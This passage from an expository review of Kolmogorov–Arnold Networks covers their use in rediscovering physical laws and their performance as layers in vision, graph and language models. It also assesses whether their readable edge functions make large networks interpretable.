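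The third model is harder. Its true edge is E + exp(p) − λ·cosh(p) = 0, where p controls how quickly the coupling between sites weakens with distance and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. Alice makes a series of choices:

| Choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN | about 75% |
| Train a larger [4, 3, 1, 1] KAN instead | 98.4% |
| Prune it to [4, 2, 1, 1] | 97.7% |
| Make every curve a line or parabola, except those for p | 97.7% |
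| Then guess that the curves for p are hyperbolic cosines | 96.9% |
| Or make them parabolas as well | 95.4% |

The automatic procedure gave a long formula full of sines and arctangents with 97.1% accuracy. Guessing the hyperbolic cosine gave a shorter one, but still not the true law:

6.92E − 6.23(−0.92λ − 1)² + 2572.45(−0.05λ + 0.95·cosh(0.11p + 0.4) − 1)² − 12.96·cosh²(0.53p + 0.16) + 19.89 = 0

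Even when given part of the answer, the KAN didn't recover exp(p) or the simple product λ·cosh(p). Someone who didn't know the law would have little reason to prefer this formula to the one with parabolas, apart from 1.5 points of accuracy. The formula locates the edge fairly well but doesn't show why it is there.

### Putting knowledge in

In August 2024, Liu and four co-authors released *KAN 2.0* to make this kind of collaboration easier. They concede that the original KAN paper equated interpretability almost entirely with extracting formulas. Chemists and biologists often study systems too complicated for a formula, and may learn enough from knowing which inputs matter or which groups of inputs act together.

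The first addition is the multiplication node, which calculates two sums of incoming curves and multiplies them. A network for xy then needs only straight lines, and a network for the mobility edge could represent αE without leftover squared terms.

Users can add inputs as well. The mass of a moving object in relativity is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where m₀ is its mass at rest, v its speed and c the speed of light. A KAN with the inputs m₀, v and c needs two layers. If the user also supplies γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), the formula is m₀γ and one layer is enough. But the user has then supplied most of the formula, and the KAN only has to select γ. With one random seed, it also used v/c. The user had to test the two candidates separately, which gave errors of 0.000002 with γ and 0.00065 with v/c.

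The "kanpiler" is a compiler that turns a known formula into a KAN. It represents the formula as a tree, then arranges the operations in layers, adding edges that pass a value on unchanged where a branch is too short. It converted all 120 Feynman equations in the test set. A scientist can start from an approximate law, make the compiled network wider or deeper, and train it on data to find corrections to the law.

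### Getting structure out

*KAN 2.0* also changes how the importance of each edge is measured. The original method used the size of the edge's function, but a large function has no effect if later functions don't depend on its output. The new method starts at the network's output and works backwards, dividing each node's importance among the edges that feed it. For (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², the old method ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂, whereas the new one correctly scores all four as equally important.

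The tree converter looks for groups of inputs that act together. In the same function, the effects of small changes in x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio x₁ to x₂, whatever x₃ and x₄ are, so x₁ and x₂ affect the output only through one combined quantity, here x₁² + x₂². The converter calculates such ratios from the network's derivatives and repeats the test on larger groups until it has a tree.

The converter also works on MLPs. In the paper's two simple examples, both a KAN and an MLP gave the correct tree after enough training. The converter doesn't use the edge functions, so its success doesn't support interpretability by construction. It can also fail on an accurate network, because a tiny, rapid ripple hardly changes the output but can greatly change the derivatives. According to the paper, the results may also depend on the random seed and the chosen thresholds.

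### Conserved quantities and Lagrangians

The examples in *KAN 2.0* are all rediscoveries. One uses a two-dimensional oscillator with position (x, y) and momentum (p_x, p_y). The KAN received the equations of motion and learned a function H whose rate of change along the motion is zero, which makes H a conserved quantity. From three random seeds, it found the energy in the x direction, the energy in the y direction and the angular momentum, xp_y − yp_x.

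The network's two multiplication nodes suited the task very well, because each of these quantities combines two products. The KAN's advantage over an existing MLP-based version of the method was a readable result. But a physicist who suspected that H was quadratic could list the ten possible products of two variables and solve a linear equation for their coefficients. That would find all three quantities at once, along with xy + p_xp_y, which is also conserved.

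Another example is the Lagrangian, a function from which physicists derive a system's equations of motion. For a pendulum, the compiler supplied the usual kinetic energy, half the square of the speed, and the KAN correctly learned the potential energy as a cosine. The software put the cosine near the top of its list of suggestions.

The software had more trouble with a particle moving close to the speed of light. It found the potential energy but could not identify the part that depends on speed, because that part is a function inside another function. The user had to assume that the inner function was a square. The software then suggested both x^(−1/2) and x^(1/2) for the outer function, and x^(1/2) fitted slightly better. The paper still chooses x^(−1/2), because kinetic energy must grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light.

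That argument applies to kinetic energy, but the Lagrangian in standard relativity contains a different term, the square root −√(1 − v²), where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This term stays finite. If the training data followed ordinary relativistic motion, the KAN's better fit was correct and the user overruled it. If the data came from the formula that the paper treats as true, the example does not describe a real relativistic particle. Either way, when several candidates fit almost equally well, the user has to choose between them using their own knowledge of physics, and can choose wrongly.

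### A black hole and a stretched material

In the black-hole example, the task was to find a change of coordinates that reveals a hidden symmetry in the black hole's equations. Physicists found this change of coordinates 17 years after Karl Schwarzschild's original solution. Liu and Tegmark had already rediscovered it with an MLP in minutes. The KAN had one input and one output, so it was just a spline, and at first it did worse, getting stuck at a loss of 10⁻³ while the MLP reached 10⁻⁸.

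The problem has two equally good solutions that differ only in sign, and the KAN had learned one on the left of the range and the other on the right. About one in three random seeds avoided this. The paper's fix was to train the KAN on the output of the MLP, which had found the answer, and then make that answer more precise by refining the KAN's grid to 1,000 intervals. This lowered the loss to 10⁻¹⁵.

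The last example is a law for how an elastic material responds to stretching. A 3 × 3 matrix F describes the deformation, and the task is to predict the stress. *KAN 2.0* generated the data from a known law for rubber-like materials. For one component of the stress, the user starts with the simpler law for small deformations, compiles it into a KAN and trains it, which reduces the loss only from 0.01 to 0.006. The user then suspects that the determinant of F matters and adds it as an input. This reduces the loss to 0.0002, and symbolification gives the correct law:

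P₁₁ = 0.42(F₁₁² + F₁₂² + F₁₃² − 1) + 0.28·log(det F)

The determinant combines six triple products, so a user who supplies it removes the hardest part of the problem. The other terms are simple squares.

For a second component of the stress, prior knowledge made the result worse. When the KAN started from the small-deformation law, it kept that law and added a few minor corrections, with a loss of 0.007. When it started from random values, it found the true formula, with a loss of 6 × 10⁻⁹. The paper suggests that starting from the law trapped training near a poor solution. Because prior knowledge influences the process, the paper values the software for letting scientists test their guesses quickly, more than for recovering the formulas.

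### Later claims

*KAN 2.0* appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025, and other groups have since claimed discoveries of their own. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (Karn and Kumar, 2026) studies systems of the form dz/dt = f(z), where z is a complex number. Its six test functions are holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense) and include z² + c, sin(z) + c and e^z + c. A [2, 5, 2] KAN learned the velocity at each point, with a penalty that encouraged the learned function to be holomorphic too.

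Karn and Kumar report that the KAN identified the right family of functions in all six cases. The software matched each edge function to one of eight candidates, which included the right answer every time. This gave only the family, such as "polynomial" or "exponential", and not the full equation with the value of c. The training data were exact velocities, so least squares on a list of complex functions such as z², z³ and e^z would have given both the family and the constant.

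The MLP in the study was more accurate than the KAN on all six systems, though it had 16 times as many parameters. On z² + c, its mean squared error was 0.002, against 0.080 for the KAN. Karn and Kumar emphasise that 10% noise raised the KAN's error by only 4% but multiplied the MLP's by 15. Even with that noise, the MLP's error was less than a third of the KAN's (0.024 against 0.078).

Improving accuracy also made the KAN harder to read. Reducing the grid size from 5 to 3 lowered its error on z² + c from 0.075 to 0.009, but Karn and Kumar kept the finer grid because the coarser curves were too hard to name. On the more physical problem of fluid flow around a cylinder, the KAN explained only a third of the variation. The software labeled its curves as polynomials, but the true function contains 1/z, which was not in the library. All the results come from a single random seed and a single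 value of c.

Two other claims from 2026 also involved laws that physicists already knew. *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* recovered the terms of a formula for particle masses but not the right ratio between them, and Slote and colleagues tested KANDy on standard equations of motion.

Among KAN results, new compact fits are easier to find than new laws. The fits include the two-input formula for the signature and Bagrow and Bongard's models of concrete strength, which have the advantage of being fitted to real measurements. But a good fit can have the wrong form, as the waves in one of the concrete models show, and it becomes a law only if it also holds for new cases. None of the KAN results described here has passed that test as a new law. The bound on the signature did, because Davies and colleagues proved it for every hyperbolic knot, but the network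 that led them to it was an MLP.

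## What happens when KAN layers replace parts of larger networks?

The networks in the scientific examples were small and consisted mostly of KAN layers. Larger networks for images, molecules and text combine MLPs with other components, and researchers have tried KAN layers in many parts of these networks. Noorizadegan and colleagues describe KAN layers as increasingly common "drop-in replacements" for MLP blocks.

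### Where the KAN layers go

In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, which can also be small patches of an image, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Most KAN transformers use KAN layers to replace only the two-layer MLP in this block. KAN layers can also replace attention's weight matrices, called projections.

A convolution with a 3 × 3 filter, 64 input channels and 64 output channels multiplies 576 numbers by a table of 36,864 weights at each position in an image. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* points out that this is an ordinary linear map, so a KAN layer can replace it, with a curve in place of each weight.

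Graph networks work on nodes joined by links, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. In one common type, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), each layer updates the numbers h_v at node v like this:

new h_v = U((1 + ε)·h_v + Σ h_u)

The sum is over the node's neighbours u, and ε is a learned constant. The update function U is normally an MLP, but the KAN version uses a KAN instead.

### The Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer

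Plain spline layers did badly in the first large test. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, Yang and Wang (2025) report testing KANs in place of the feed-forward blocks of the vision transformer (ViT), a standard transformer for images. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photos in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.9% at the smallest model size and from 78.8% to 62.9% at the next, even though the KAN versions had more than twice as many parameters. The largest version, with 200 million parameters, failed to train.

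Yang and Wang blame the slow spline recursion, the separate function on every connection, and poor starting weights. Their Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer (KAT) uses the grouped rational functions described earlier, with eight groups per layer. Evaluating one of these functions takes 21 operations, compared with 204 for a cubic B-spline with G = 3.

The starting weights matter because a signal that grows or shrinks in every layer soon becomes useless for training. Suppose a layer computes y = Σ w_i·F(x_i) from d inputs, with random weights that average zero. Then

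Var(y) = d·Var(w)·E[F(x)²]

For the output to have the same variance as the input, the weights need a variance of Var(x)/(d·E[F(x)²]). Yang and Wang first set the coefficients of F to approximate a known function and then calculate this value numerically. For SiLU with 768 inputs of variance 1, the required variance is about 0.0037. The first rational layer in each block starts as F(x) = x and the second as SiLU, so the block is practically an ordinary MLP before training.

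They tested these changes on the smallest model:

| Basis | Functions shared in groups | New starting weights | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-spline | No | No | 64.9% | 43 hours |
| B-spline | Yes | No | 62.2% | 20 hours |
| B-spline | Yes | Yes | 73.0% | 20 hours |
| Rational | No | Yes | 74.8% | 38 hours |
| Rational | Yes | No | 53.2% | 12 hours |
| Rational | Yes | Yes | 74.6% | 12 hours |

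The starting weights made by far the largest difference to accuracy, while sharing functions mainly saved time. With good starting weights, even grouped splines slightly outperformed the standard ViT. Yang and Wang did not test separate splines with the new starting weights, so the plain KAN may have failed more because of its starting weights than because of its architecture.

The full ImageNet results also include DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but a better training recipe:

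| Size | Parameters | ViT | DeiT | KAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.7 million | 72.7% | 72.2% | 74.6% |
| Small | 22.1 million | 78.8% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Base | 86.6 million | 79.1% | 81.8% | 82.3% |

Yang and Wang emphasise that KAT, at its largest size, scores about three points higher than ViT. DeiT is the fairer baseline because KAT mostly follows its training recipe, and the gain over DeiT shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.5 as the models grow. In object detection, the gain over a standard transformer also shrinks with size, from 3.0 points to 1.4.

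The networks in each row have the same number of parameters and need nearly the same number of operations, but Raffel and Chen found that KAT trains far more slowly. KAT also started with attention weights set by a technique called mimetic initialization, which the paper doesn't mention using for the baselines.

Some of the gain came from making the activation function learnable. An ordinary MLP with learnable rational activations reached 73.6% at the smallest size, about halfway between the standard MLP and KAT. Small differences in this comparison warrant caution, because the MLP scored 2.9 points lower with SiLU than with GELU, the standard activation in these models, even though the two curves are very similar.

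### Eight curves instead of 147,456

In the smallest KAT, the first layer of each feed-forward block has 192 inputs and 768 outputs, so a plain KAN would learn 147,456 curves there, one for each connection. KAT learns eight curves and 147,456 weights, so a user inspecting a particular connection again sees a number rather than a curve. Yang and Wang acknowledge that their layer is "not a pure KAN model" and describe it as a specialised MLP.

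The eight curves are easy to plot but reveal little. When Yang and Wang plotted the trained functions of their small model, most were close to F(x) = x, so most of what the network had learned must have been in the weights.

A transformer from September 2026 involves a similar trade-off. *Rethinking Vision Architectures with Gated Linear Attention and KAN* presents LKAT, which uses Gaussian KAN layers and a faster form of attention. Doubling the number of Gaussians from four to eight left the parameter count almost unchanged at about 93 million, which would be impossible if every connection had its own coefficients. According to the paper's formulas, each input passes through one curve, and a weight matrix then combines the results.

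The paper compares LKAT with ViTs on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. A second model, rbfKAT, almost exactly matches the ViTs in parameters and operations:

| Size | ViT | rbfKAT | LKAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 76.4% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| Small | 80.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Base | 78.7% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Large | 71.6% | – | 83.2% |

The paper emphasises that LKAT keeps improving with size while ViT does not, but the ViT was probably not trained well, since its large version is nine points less accurate than its small one. All the models used the same recipe, which had no weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that Yang and Wang did use. The small ViT beat the base LKAT with less than a quarter of the parameters. The large LKAT was the most accurate model in the comparison, but it also uses different attention, so its lead can't be attributed to its KAN layers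 alone.

### Attention and convolutions

Alves and Vicente tested spline layers in the attention projections of a small language model, trained on 60,000 short conversations with a fish character. With splines only in the feed-forward blocks, the validation loss was 0.2883. Adding them to the projections lowered it slightly, to 0.2867, but took 2.6 times the training time. The standard transformer had a lower loss than either, 0.2770, though the spline models had 12–15% fewer parameters.

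In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Attention*, Maity, Hitsman and colleagues (2025) make the attention operation itself learnable. Their design for vision transformers works with several bases, including splines, wavelets and Fourier functions.

In convolutional networks, the extra parameters are a serious problem. With G = 5 and k = 3, the 36,864 weights in the earlier example become about 369,000 parameters. *Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) argues that a fair comparison requires narrower KAN layers to compensate. In this example, the 64 channels would drop to about 20.

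Accounts of the early results differ. *Rethinking Vision Architectures* reports that a convolutional KAN by Bodner and colleagues used its parameters more efficiently on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Yang and Wang cite the same work among early vision studies in which KANs failed to match standard networks. Both can be right, because a network can be accurate for its size and still be less accurate than a larger one.

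### Molecules and other graphs

KAN layers have done better in graph networks, especially at predicting the properties of molecules. Bresson, Nikolentzos and colleagues (2024), in *KAGNNs*, replaced the update functions of several standard graph networks with KANs, using either B-splines or Gaussians. These layers keep a separate curve for each connection. On two molecular datasets, they compared the KANs with a GIN. On three citation networks, where the task is to predict a paper's topic, they used a well-tuned graph convolutional network (GCN):

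| Task | Standard network | B-spline KAN | Gaussian KAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC, solubility (error) | 0.413 | 0.300 | 0.303 |
| QM9, 12 quantum properties (error) | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| Cora (accuracy) | 81.6% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| CiteSeer (accuracy) | 71.6% | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| A larger citation network (accuracy) | 71.7% | 70.6% | 71.4% |

The B-spline KANs cut the error by 27% on ZINC and 36% on QM9, averaged over ten runs. Bresson and colleagues tuned both kinds of network and allowed the MLPs to be wider, but the ranges they list give 420 combinations of settings for the B-spline KAN and only 36 for the GIN.

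A stronger baseline left less room for improvement. Yang and Wang used a graph transformer with about 500,000 parameters, which was already more accurate with ordinary MLPs than Bresson and colleagues' KANs. Adding their grouped rational layers lowered its error on ZINC from 0.226 to 0.211. This 7% gain is about the size of the variation between runs.

On the citation networks, tuning mattered far more than the choice of layer. In a setup without most of the usual training techniques, the GCN correctly classified 53.2% of the papers in the largest network and the B-spline KAN 53.8%. Bresson and colleagues point out that researchers developed these techniques for standard networks and that KANs may need their own.

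Some of the largest gains came from replacing something weaker than an MLP. A GCN layer has only one weight matrix followed by a fixed nonlinearity. On NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, switching to B-spline KANs raised the GCN's accuracy from 60% to 74%. The GIN, which already had MLPs, improved only from 79% to 80%. A Gaussian KAN did as well as the GIN with 107,000 parameters instead of 1.6 million, although this doesn't show that the GIN needed to be that large.

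*Kolmogorov-Arnold graph neural networks for chemically informed prediction tasks on inorganic nanomaterials* (2025) also reports significant gains in classification, but the KANs often needed more parameters to achieve them.

### Language models

Alves and Vicente's main experiment replaced the feed-forward blocks of a 13.8-million-parameter language model. They trained each version ten times, with different random seeds, on about 10 million words of transcribed speech and language addressed to children. They included both the standard MLP and SwiGLU, an MLP variant common in large language models, in which one set of values scales another. The Chebyshev and rational versions keep the MLP's two weight matrices and share learned functions within groups.

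The validation loss measures how much probability a model gives to the correct next token, and lower is better. The grammar test contains 59,875 pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability:

| Feed-forward block | Validation loss | Grammar test | Supplementary grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
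| Chebyshev KAN | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| Rational KAN | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Standard MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The differences in loss were small but very consistent across seeds. Both KANs had lower loss than the standard MLP, but neither beat SwiGLU. Lower loss did not consistently lead to better test scores. The rational KAN beat the MLP by a statistically significant 0.7 points on the main grammar test, but the MLP did best on the supplementary one. All four models scored at chance on a test of world knowledge.

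Versions with a separate function on every connection did worse. One used B-splines, and another, MLPEdge, put a tiny MLP with one input and one output on each connection. On a smaller selection of the grammar pairs, both scored about 59%, compared with about 63% for the versions in the table. Both also had a validation loss about 0.25 higher. Size alone doesn't explain this, because on the fish conversations an MLPEdge model with as many parameters as the standard one also had a higher loss (0.2862 against 0.2770).

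The lack of a hidden layer may explain part of the gap. Each of these blocks is a single layer of 384 × 384 functions, so each output is a sum of functions of individual inputs, whereas a standard feed-forward block can also represent interactions between inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well two or more layers of separate curves would work.

The gap remained in larger models. Alves and Vicente trained a standard transformer with 124 million parameters and an MLPEdge version with 125 million on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared the models by perplexity, where a score of 20 means that predicting the next token is roughly as hard as guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. The standard model reached 16.58 and the MLPEdge model 20.96. The difference in loss was 0.23, about the same as in the small models. Each result comes from a single run.

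At 286 million parameters, the rational KAN did worse than SwiGLU on general text, again with one run each. After 2,520 training steps, SwiGLU's loss was 0.846 bits per byte of text, while the rational KAN's was 0.890 with four groups and 0.903 with eight. The better KAN's loss was 5% higher than SwiGLU's, compared with less than 1% higher in the small models. With gentler training settings and twice as many steps, the four-group KAN reached 0.862, still worse than SwiGLU's loss after half as many steps.

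## Do readable edge functions make a large network understandable?

Alves and Vicente's B-spline language model predicted text slightly worse than a standard transformer, but it keeps a separate curve on every feed-forward connection. This makes it a good test of whether a larger network can be as readable as a small KAN.

The answer depends on what counts as understanding. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that many papers called models interpretable without defining the term, so he separated several senses of it. A model is simulatable if a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a decision tree, for example, a node might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.

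Claims about KANs often rest on a weaker standard, that people can inspect each part of the model and see exactly what it computes. A spline KAN of any size meets it. Simulatability and decomposability are harder to achieve, and even a network that is easy to simulate can be puzzling. The multiplication network from the first section takes only six function values and three additions to evaluate. Yet when a KAN of the same shape learned xy as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, the developers had to think before they recognised the formula, which *KAN 2.0* calls "far from obvious".

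Lipton argues that no type of model is interpretable in itself. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. By the same reasoning, a KAN's interpretability depends as much on its size as on its design.

### The case for exact parts

In the standard version of the language model, each input to a feed-forward block affects an output through 1,536 hidden units. Each unit also receives the other 383 inputs, so the effect of raising one input depends on the values of the others. A researcher can delete or change a single weight, but that weight is only part of one of the many paths from an input to an output.

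In the B-spline version, the block is a single KAN layer, and each output is

y_j = f_{j,1}(x₁) + f_{j,2}(x₂) + … + f_{j,384}(x₃₈₄)

This is an additive model, so f_{j,i} is the whole effect of input i on output j within the block, whatever the other inputs are. A researcher can plot, delete or replace this function without changing the other terms.

Alves and Vicente drew similar curves for the MLP by varying one input and holding the others at zero. These curves were about as nonlinear as the KAN's, but they describe the MLP only in that artificial case, while the KAN's curves are exact for any input. That exactness helps anyone who wants to study or alter a block piece by piece. The experiments tested deleting curves but not editing them.

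### The audit

Alves and Vicente rebuilt all 884,736 edge functions of the model trained on fish conversations, 384 × 384 in each of six layers. The grid size was 2. They calculated each function at 200 points across its input range and measured its nonlinearity as

‖f − f_line‖ / ‖f‖

Here f_line is the straight line that best fits f, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a curve, ignoring sign. A straight line scores 0. They called a function clearly nonlinear if it scored above 0.1, and inactive if its activity, a separate score calculated from the curve, was at most 0.01. By these definitions, 87.8% of the functions were clearly nonlinear and 0.4%, about 3,500, were inactive.

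They also tried to match the 50 most active functions in each layer with a simple formula: a line, a parabola, a cubic, one of two S-shaped curves, or x·SiLU(x). For 93.3% of them, one of these formulas captured more than 99% of the variation over the observed range. Cubics were the most common match. This test covered 300 functions, or 0.03% of the total.

Finally, they looked for basic shapes that could be combined to rebuild all the curves in a layer. Their method, functional principal component analysis, finds the shape that accounts for the most variation among the curves, then the shape that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. Four shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in every layer.

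The results were almost the same for five models trained on the language addressed to children. The last column of the table shows what the same measurements gave for a network with random starting values and no training:

| Measure | Fish conversations | Language for children | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) nonlinearity | 0.281 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Clearly nonlinear | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
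| Inactive | 0.40% | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Variation captured by four shapes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Most active curves that fit a simple formula | 93.3% | 92.8% | 64.3% |

Only the last row changes much with training. Its rise from about 64% to 93% is evidence that training makes the most active curves simpler. The paper's abstract emphasizes the nonlinear and inactive percentages, but these are nearly the same in an untrained network, so they aren't evidence of what the model learned. The nonlinear percentage is high even before training because a random mixture of curved bumps is seldom straight.

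### Why the curves look alike

With G = 2 and k = 3, an edge function is a weighted sum of five B-splines and the SiLU term. Every curve in a layer is therefore a mixture of the same six functions, so six basic shapes can always rebuild them all, even if the weights are random. The six functions also overlap heavily, which helps explain why four shapes can rebuild the curves almost exactly. The 99.9% did not change when Alves and Vicente varied the size of the random starting weights a hundredfold.

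The good fit to simple formulas also depends on the grid. A cubic spline on two intervals consists of two cubic pieces that meet at a point t with the same height, slope and curvature. It can therefore be written as

a + bx + cx² + dx³ + e·max(0, x − t)³

The first four terms are an ordinary cubic, so a cubic from the list of formulas only has to approximate the last term and the SiLU. A grid of five intervals has four terms like the last one, and a grid of ten has nine.

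To see how much the grid mattered, Alves and Vicente trained the model again with finer ones:

| Grid size | Validation loss | Variation captured by four shapes | Most active curves that fit a simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

The 97% differs from the 93.3% above because it comes from the model trained for this comparison. The model with grid size 20 never trained properly. The paper describes the other three losses as comparable and concludes that the readable curves are a property of the small basis. That is probably right for grid size 5. The case is weaker for grid size 10, where the loss is 0.083 higher than at grid size 2, about seven times the gap between the grid-2 KAN and the MLP. Some of the roughness there could come from poorer training.

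The table also favors KANs in one respect: the coarsest grid gave both the simplest curves and the best predictions, so users of the audited model don't have to trade accuracy for simpler curves. But the network as a whole is still complicated, with 147,456 connections per layer, nearly all of them active. With its simple "atoms" and complicated connections, it fits Liu's description of an MLP in *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* better than his description of a KAN.

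### What pruning shows

To find out how many of those connections the model needed, Alves and Vicente set the least active edge functions to zero. For comparison, they removed hidden neurons from the MLP, starting with those that were least active on real data. They also removed edges and neurons at random. The table gives the resulting increase in validation loss:

| Share removed | KAN, least active | KAN, random | MLP, least active | MLP, random |
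|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

Removing 20–25% of the KAN's edge functions had almost no effect on its performance, but neither did removing a similar share of the MLP's neurons. Up to 30%, removing the MLP's neurons at random did slightly less damage than removing them by rank. Both networks evidently had spare capacity. Pruning tests for that redundancy and provides little evidence about whether anyone can read what remains.

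The activity score is still useful for finding edges that a KAN can do without, and a program can calculate it from the curves without running the model on any text. But the score only measures whether an edge matters, not what it does, and removing a quarter of the edges still leaves 663,552.

### Too many curves, and no names for their inputs

At ten seconds per curve, looking once at every curve in the audited model would take 307 eight-hour days. The same design with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model (12 layers, each 768 wide) would have about 7.1 million curves. Simulating the audited model would be harder still, because every token passes through all 884,736 functions and through the attention layers, which the audit doesn't cover. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly argues that nobody can work out a decision in their head from a very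 large number of rules, even if each rule is simple.

Statistics such as "87.8% nonlinear" summarize the many edge functions as a group, but they don't explain why the model produced one word rather than another.

A single curve is also hard to interpret without knowing what its input and output represent. Suppose a plot shows that as input 217 rises from −1 to 1, the block adds 0.3 to output 40. In a model of house prices, the input might be floor area and the output a price. In the language model, both are hidden coordinates, positions in a list of 384 numbers that training has filled with whatever helps prediction. Lipton notes that decomposability requires inputs that people can interpret individually, which rules out models with anonymous features. The language model's hidden coordinates are anonymous in this sense, so the curve describes the relationship between them exactly but doesn't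 yet explain what it means.

Naming the inputs helps, but it isn't enough to make a model understandable. In one of Lipton's examples, a linear model can link vaccination to higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

### Several features in one coordinate

A hidden coordinate may not have a single meaning. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the network then represents each feature as a direction across many neurons, although some neurons may still have a single meaning.

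Superposition works because only a few features are active at any time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) reports ample evidence of it in trained models. For example, the vector for the word "tie" combines a component related to clothing with one related to records of competitions.

A small example shows how this affects a KAN. Suppose a network stores three features in two coordinates:

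| Active feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If an edge function on the first coordinate has a peak at −0.5, the network could be responding to B or to C. To tell which, the reader has to combine that curve with the one on the second coordinate. In a model with 384 coordinates and features spread over many of them, the reader may have to combine hundreds of curves.

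Alves and Vicente present explicit edge functions as an alternative to polysemantic hidden units. Their KAN block removes the 1,536 hidden units inside the MLP block, but its inputs and outputs can still be polysemantic.

KANs could arguably reduce the problem. The first step in an MLP block is a weight matrix that can pick out any direction, so a feature doesn't need its own coordinate. A KAN layer applies its curves to each coordinate separately, which might lead training to align features with coordinates, though the audit did not test this.

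An earlier attempt to make neurons interpretable by design succeeded only in part, which is a reason for caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes SoLU, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. Strongly active neurons suppress the others. With SoLU, more neurons had a single meaning, but the network also packed many features into the weakly active neurons, and a later normalisation step amplified them again. Training still rewards a network for storing many features in little space, so the network may learn to do so in a way its designers didn't anticipate.

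### Circuits and readers

Even if every coordinate in a network had a clear meaning, researchers would still need to explain how the coordinates interact to produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish this kind of explanation from the units of analysis, such as features. Researchers call the interacting parts a circuit. They test a proposed circuit by removing it to see whether the behaviour disappears, and by disabling everything else to see whether the behaviour survives.

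Weight-sparse transformers have passed tests of this kind. Unlike KANs, which make each connection more informative, they have fewer connections. During training, researchers keep only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain. The circuits for particular tasks become much smaller, and experiments confirmed that they were both necessary and sufficient for those tasks. The method needs much more computing power and usually makes predictions worse, and Barez and colleagues report that it is still hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

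There is less evidence for KANs. The survey's entry on them mentions rediscovered physical equations but no circuit, and adds that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models. Alves and Vicente write that claims about circuits in their model would need separate interventions. Modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, would be a natural place to start. Researchers have already worked out how small standard networks do it, so they could check whether a KAN's curves make the method easier to find.

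Whether a model is understandable is also a question about people. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

where people try to predict what the model will do on new inputs. They also suggest testing whether an explanation helps people to repair errors, and whether different people interpret it in the same way. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey to measure both of Lipton's properties for mathematical formulas. For simulatability, people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. For decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes.

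Someone could run the same survey with KAN diagrams of increasing size, but such tests are hard to find. KAN papers mostly rely on plots, formula fits and their authors' judgement.

A study of a different kind of model shows why testing explanations on people matters. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images, with and without help from a model that explains its estimates by comparison with typical examples. Seeing the model's prediction cut the sonographers' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation cut it to 14.3, but this further reduction was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without.

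### Attribution methods for KANs

Some researchers add separate explanation methods to KANs, which they wouldn't need if construction were enough to make the networks understandable. *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) warns that composing many functions can hide the relationships in complex data, and that KANs are still harder to interpret than decision trees or linear regression. It suggests adding SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction and also work for other kinds of model.

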